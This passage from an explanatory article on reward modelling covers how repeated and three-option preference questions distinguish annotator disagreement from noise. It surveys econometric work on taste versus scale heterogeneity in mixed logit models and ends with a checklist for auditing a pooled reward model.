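0.652² + 0.348² = 0.55.

In the 70/30 group, they match with probability

0.881² + 0.119² = 0.79,

because the minority repeat B as reliably as the majority repeat A.

| Group | A both times | B both times | One of each | Answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at +0.63 | 42.6% | 12.1% | 45.4% | 55% |
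| 40% at +2, 60% with no preference | 46.0% | 15.6% | 38.4% | 62% |
| 70% at +2, 30% at −2 | 54.7% | 24.3% | 21.0% | 79% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. Score an answer of A as +1 and an answer of B as −1, and let m be one person's average score on the question. They define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of m across people. If a person's two answers are independent draws, their product averages m². Averaging over people and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the variance of m, so τ equals the covariance between first and second answers. It follows that

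(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person changes answer) = τ/2.

In the 70/30 group, two people drawn at random disagree 45.4% of the time, while one person changes their answer 21.0% of the time, so τ is about 0.49. In the uniform group, both rates are 45.4%, so τ is zero. The proof doesn't use the logistic formula or any other model of how people choose.

About 40 people are enough to tell a match rate of 55% from one of 79%, with a roughly 5% risk of error in each direction. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires much more data because it has to cover every possible population. With a threshold halfway between the two values of τ, it requires about 2,600 repeated pairs and 10,300 single labels.

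A positive τ shows that people differ, but not that anyone prefers B. If the match rate is higher than A's overall share, however, someone must prefer B. To see why, suppose nobody does, so that each person chooses A with some probability q of at least one half. A person's two answers then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². Since 1 − q is no larger than q, this is at most q² + q(1 − q), which is q. Averaged over people, the match rate therefore can't exceed A's overall share. In the 70/30 group, the match rate is 79% and A's share is 65.2%, so some members must prefer B. A match rate below A's share doesn't show whether anyone prefers B.

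### What the repeated question assumes

The most fragile assumption is that people don't remember their first answer. If 54% of the uniform group remember it and repeat it, the group's match rate rises to 79%, and a group without any disagreement looks exactly like the 70/30 group. Giving people other work between the two questions helps, as it did for Ana and Ben. So does replacing the repeated question with a different one that offers a choice between the same qualities, such as a new blunt answer and a new hedged one.

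Waiting longer makes memory less of a problem but gives people time to change their minds. If everyone in the 70/30 group drew a new preference between the two questions, with the same odds, the match rate would fall to 55% and all the disagreement would look like noise.

Annotators can also answer consistently out of habit rather than preference. An annotator who always clicks the answer on the left will make the same choices both times if the order stays the same, so the order should change when the questions are repeated. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a stable misreading of the instructions also counts towards τ.

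Repeating the question also doesn't show how often people have no preference. Everyone in the uniform group might lean slightly towards A, or everyone might have no view 70% of the time and click at random because the form requires a choice. The repeated answers would look the same in either case. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" button identifies how common such responses are but not τ, so an engineer who wants both numbers needs to add the button and repeat the question.

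Three simulated situations illustrate this. One calls for cleaning up noise, one for personalising the system, and one for asking again, but all three have the same shares of A and B. A rule that used only single labels did little better than chance at telling them apart. Only repeating questions and including a "no preference" option together identified all three reliably. The simulated data come from the model used in the proofs, so the simulations test the arithmetic but not how real annotators behave.

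### Choosing among three options

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that binary comparisons can't identify the types of annotator in a population if each person makes only one, but that choices among three options can. The negative result doesn't apply to the repeated-question example, because that example links two answers from the same person.

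In their model, a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the weights vary across people, and choices follow the logit formula. In their proof, half the population has some set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed. Choices between any two options then split 50/50 across the population, whatever the weights are.

The problem goes beyond even splits. Because the logistic curve is symmetric around zero, one comparison per person reveals only how many more people hold a set of weights than hold its opposite. Suppose that one unit of bluntness is worth +2 to 70% of people and −2 to 30%. The surplus is 40%. In another population, 40% of people value a unit at +2 and the rest don't care about bluntness, so the surplus is again 40%. If one answer is δ units blunter than another, its share is

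0.3 + 0.4 × σ(2δ)

in both populations. They agree on every pair of answers that anyone could show them. (The uniform group is easier to rule out. Doubling the difference in bluntness would raise its share of A to 78%, but the 70/30 group's only to 69%.)

Now let each person pick a favourite from three answers with 0, 1 and 2 units of bluntness.

| Population | Bluntest | Middle | Least blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
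| 70% like bluntness, 30% dislike it | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 40% like it, 60% don't care | 55% | 25% | 21% |

People with strong opposite tastes leave the middle answer alone, while people who don't care choose it as often as the others.

The mathematical reason is the curvature of the choice probability. When all the options are equally good, each is chosen with the same probability p, and the second derivative of an option's probability with respect to that option's reward is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The variance of people's tastes affects choice probabilities through this term, which is zero with two options (p = ½) and 2/27 with three (p = ⅓).

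Chidambaram and colleagues take the positive result from a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012. The theorem requires an unlimited number of people, each of whom makes at least one choice among three or more options. The features must vary freely over a range that includes zero, and people's tastes must be unrelated to the options they see. The moments of the taste distribution (its mean, variance and so on) must not grow too fast. The normal distribution meets this condition, but the lognormal that economists often use for price does not.

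The theorem also depends on the logit formula being right, because any departure from the formula counts as taste. As with the pony and the two bicycles, one choice per person can't show whether tastes differ between people or change within each person from day to day. Repeating the question to the same person can show this, but it reveals less about the shape of the distribution of tastes.

Many binary comparisons from one person can also distinguish disagreement from noise. Chidambaram and colleagues show that these comparisons determine the person's weights if there are at least as many comparisons as features and the comparisons vary in every direction. Their proof assumes that the person's choice probability on each comparison is known, so in practice even more answers are needed. A reward model with 4,096 features would need thousands of labels from each annotator.

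They compared choices between two options with choices among three, using simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once from phrases in a personality questionnaire. The accuracies below are for the model that suited each personality best.

| Training | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
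| Types estimated from choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types estimated from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the opposed types, but most of the gap to the last row remained, so the types were hard to estimate even though they could be identified in principle. The opposed types' preferences nearly cancelled out in the pooled model, whose average reward margins for them were 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.98 and 1.23 for models that knew the true types.

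### The dispute over random scale

Repeated choices can therefore reveal that people differ. Econometricians have argued over whether such data can also separate taste variation from scale heterogeneity.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, whose published version appeared in 2010, proposed a model with a random term for each. In its simplest form, person i's fitted weights are

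θ(i) = β(i) × [w̄ + d(i)],

where w̄ is the average set of weights, d(i) is the person's own deviation from it, and β(i) is a positive number that multiplies all of the weights at once. A mixed logit with normally distributed weights leaves β(i) out. On ten sets of survey choices, covering medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery and other products, two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters always preferred a model with a random β. The full model won on seven data sets and a version in which only β varied won on three. Fiebig and colleagues report that it copes better with people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and with people whose choices look nearly random.

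In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) argue that choices depend only on θ, the product of taste and scale. Fitting a random term for each gives θ a more flexible distribution, and any improvement in fit may come from that flexibility. Many researchers had taken such results to mean that the model separates taste from scale.

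They demonstrate this on a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

| Distribution of weights | Without a random β | With a random β |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,379 | −10,257 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,664 | −9,367 |
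| Normal, correlated | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,463 | −9,326 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,327 | −9,324 |

With normal weights, adding a random β improves the fit by about 300 units for a single extra parameter. This large improvement may not show that people differ in how noisily they choose, because multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal β also changes the shape of its distribution.

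Multiplying two lognormal variables gives another lognormal variable, so the lognormal rows are a fair test. Uncorrelated weights with a random β reach −9,326, and correlated weights without one reach −9,327. These are the same model written in two ways, with five parameters each, yet the first version shows a large and highly significant spread in β. A model with both correlated weights and a random β has one parameter too many, and its estimated spread in β is indistinguishable from zero. An analyst could therefore report a great deal of scale heterogeneity or none, from the same choice data and with the same fit.

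Assuming that only scale varies between people can also distort the estimates of their tastes. When Hess and Rose gave everyone the same relative weights and let only the scale β differ, the estimated value of an hour's travel fell from 38 Danish kroner to less than 9.

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains the problem through correlations between weights. A person with a high β has large weights on everything, so variation in β makes all the weights rise and fall together. Correlated tastes can produce the same pattern. Households that respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, perhaps because they like incentives. If the correlation between the two weights is 0.3, no analysis of the choices can determine how much of it comes from β. With ten attributes, a full mixed logit estimates 45 such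 correlations. The usual version of the generalised model estimates only one, which absorbs whatever correlation exists and is then interpreted as scale.

Hess, Rose and Train are right that choices cannot separate differences in taste from differences in error scale. Fiebig and colleagues already acknowledge in their working paper that a model in which only the error scale varies is equivalent to one in which all of a person's weights grow or shrink in proportion. Their evidence still shows that weights often have a more extreme distribution than the normal, but the cause could be either taste or scale.

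Hess and Rose suggest relating β to something measured, such as the complexity of the question, or combining the choices with separate evidence on how engaged each respondent was. An analyst using either approach can still attribute a difference in taste to β if the measured variable also affects what people want.

### What repeated choices leave open

This dispute doesn't undermine the repeated-question test, which measures a different quantity. With enough answers from one person, the test can estimate that person's log-odds on each question, which equal β times their reward margin. It can't separate these two factors, but the signs of the log-odds and their ratios across questions don't depend on β.

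Suppose Ana's fitted weights are 2 for accuracy and 1 for bluntness, and a second annotator's are 1 and 0.5. The second annotator may care half as much as Ana about both qualities, or care as much as Ana but choose half as consistently, and more answers won't show which. A third annotator has weights of 1 and −0.5. Multiplying Ana's weights by a positive β can't produce these, so Ana and the third annotator disagree about bluntness. Someone with weights of 1 and 1 also disagrees with Ana, because they value the two qualities equally and Ana doesn't.

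Repeated and varied choices can separate disagreement about relative values from noise, but they can't separate how strongly people feel from how consistently they answer. Each person's margin depends on both, so averaging the margins gives more influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more.

Even a perfectly measured β might not reflect carelessness. Hess and Train define scale heterogeneity as differences in how much people respond to factors outside the model. A feature missing from the model can therefore lower β, as it did for Bobu and colleagues' robot.

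### Which models can use the extra data

Several kinds of model can use linked or richer answers, but they separate different things.

| Model | Data it needs | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit | Several choices per person, or choices among three or more options | Spread of tastes from the remaining error | Strength of feeling from consistency |
| Latent classes | The same | Types of people with different rewards | Differences within a type from noise |
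| A reward for each annotator, partly pooled | Annotator identities and many varied comparisons | One person's relative values from another's | Strength of feeling from consistency |
| A noise level for each prompt | Several comparisons per prompt, and ideally ratings of strength | Clear prompts from unclear ones | Disagreement between people from noise within them |

In the Danish survey, a mixed logit with correlated normal weights gives an average cost coefficient 5.3 times that of the standard logit and an average time coefficient 2.9 times as large. These averages should be treated with caution, because the same fit implies that 37% of people prefer a longer journey. Lognormal weights rule out that preference. With them, the typical probability that the model assigns to a person's actual choice is 58%, compared with 51% for the standard logit. Hess and Train recommend estimating all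 the correlations where possible, but cite tests on ten data sets in which simpler versions often did as well.

Hess and van Cranenburgh found in 2025 that mixtures fit better than simpler models but rarely forecast better, which is consistent with Cramer's simulations of omitted variables. An engineer who needs only population forecasts may therefore gain little from a mixture. However, if a simpler model forecasts as well as a mixture, that isn't evidence that everyone wants the same thing.

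A latent class model assumes that annotators fall into a few types, each with its own reward. Chidambaram and colleagues fit one with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given their choices. The second retrains a language model for each type, weighting each annotator's labels by that probability. In the 70/30 group, one label for B leaves a 24% chance that the annotator belongs to the majority and made a mistake. A second label for B lowers this to 4%.

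Chidambaram and colleagues tried the method on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 1,500 simulated users who each answered 32 questions. Accuracy averaged 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for a single model, and the reward margins were 29% to 39% larger. They suggest that the method found structure that the country labels miss, because its margins also exceeded those of models trained on each country separately. But larger margins without better accuracy could equally be overconfidence, and their measure picks the model with the largest margin for each country. The models trained on each country separately had margins only 0% to 20% larger than the single model's, so there was little shrinkage to undo in these data.

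Fitting a separate reward to each annotator would avoid the need for types, but few annotators give enough labels. Partial pooling, which Raj used on the PRISM ratings, handles this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average. If the answers of someone in the 70/30 minority point to a margin of −2, partial pooling gives an estimate of about −1.0 after five answers and −1.65 after twenty, using a normal approximation. Revelt and Train's study of electricity customers showed a similar benefit from more choices per person.

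The pull towards the average is strongest for people with the most unusual tastes, whose disagreement matters most. Fiebig and colleagues cite a warning that assuming tastes are normally distributed shrinks the estimates for these people so heavily that correcting them may take a great deal of data per person. A mixture of several normal distributions reduces this problem by allowing for separate clusters.

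A model can instead give each annotator a personal noise level, but then it needs assumptions about what people share. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is and adds a penalty to the fit, partly because the data alone don't determine the parameters. It assumes that one language model beats another at the same average rate for every user, which excludes a user who consistently prefers the other model.

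The last row of the table is a heteroskedastic Bradley–Terry model, meaning its noise level varies. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* estimates a noise level q for each prompt using annotators' ratings of preference strength. It converts each rating into a required margin in units of reward. To score a comparison, it subtracts this margin from the reward difference and divides the result by q.

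Suppose that the required margin is 1 for each of the comparisons A over B, B over C and A over C. Adding the scores of the first two comparisons and subtracting the score of the third cancels all the rewards and leaves −1/q, so q can be calculated. If the required margin for A over C were 2, the margins would cancel too and q would remain unknown. The paper proves that, in general, q can be recovered exactly when the required margins cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers attached to the answers. A single comparison never meets this condition, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers, so the method shares information across prompts by predicting q from their text and other details.

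An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method and a correction for length beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 test prompts, as judged by a reward model. With q fixed at 1, the figure was 56.6%. Without the length correction, learning the noise level made little difference (55.8% compared with 54.8%). All these results come from one training seed. The paper also warns that the fitted q may reflect task difficulty or errors in the models used to estimate it, so the gain doesn't show that q measures annotator noise. Even a correct q wouldn't show whether people disagree with each other about a prompt or each find it confusing.

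### Checking an existing pooled model

An engineer who already has a pooled reward model can run these checks in order, starting with those that need no new data.

1. List the decisions that depend on the size of a margin or on β, such as the KL coefficient, a cost threshold or a rule for deferring to a person. If there are none, only the ranking of contested answers needs checking.

2. Find out whether anyone reduced the labels to majority votes or removed contested pairs before training, since both inflate margins. If the original labels or the annotators' identities are missing, the checks that link answers will need new data.

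3. Compare predicted and observed shares on held-out pairs with several labels each. A model that predicts 65% where people split 65/35 describes the population correctly, and its small margin doesn't show what caused the split. If the predictions are wrong, fix overfitting or a missing feature before looking for types of people.

4. Test whether the observed log-odds add up around loops of three answers, allowing for sampling error. If they don't, see whether the worst misfits involve the same feature, such as length or tone. This is a reason to suspect disagreement but not proof, since limited attention can produce loops too.

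5. Use the annotators' identities to see whether the same people dissent together. Divide each person's labels into two halves and measure how far they depart from the pooled prediction in each, for example by favouring shorter answers than the model expects. If the departures are only noise, those in one half will be unrelated to those in the other.

6. Ask a sample of annotators some of the questions again, with the order of the answers reversed, other work in between and a "no preference" option. Compare how often one person changes their answer with how often two people disagree on the same question. The comparison can be averaged over many questions, so no single pair needs 40 annotators. Count disagreements between actual pairs of people instead of computing them from the observed share. With five single labels on a question that divides people like the 70/30 group, squaring the observed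 average would make τ about 0.18 too low, more than a third of its true value.

7. If people do differ, fit a mixture or partly pooled rewards and test them on held-out labels from annotators whose other labels the model has seen. Testing on strangers would mostly measure population shares, which the pooled model may already predict well. Then average the individual margins and compare them with the pooled margin on the same pairs. Annotators with few labels need care, because someone who always picks A has an infinite estimated margin without partial pooling and one that is probably too small with it.

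8. Recompute the decisions from the first check with the individual margins. Before describing any remaining difference in β as carelessness, fix the scale with something other than the choices, such as a bonus of known value. Repeat the estimate on questions with larger and smaller margins, because a β fitted to a mixed group at one margin can be wrong at another.
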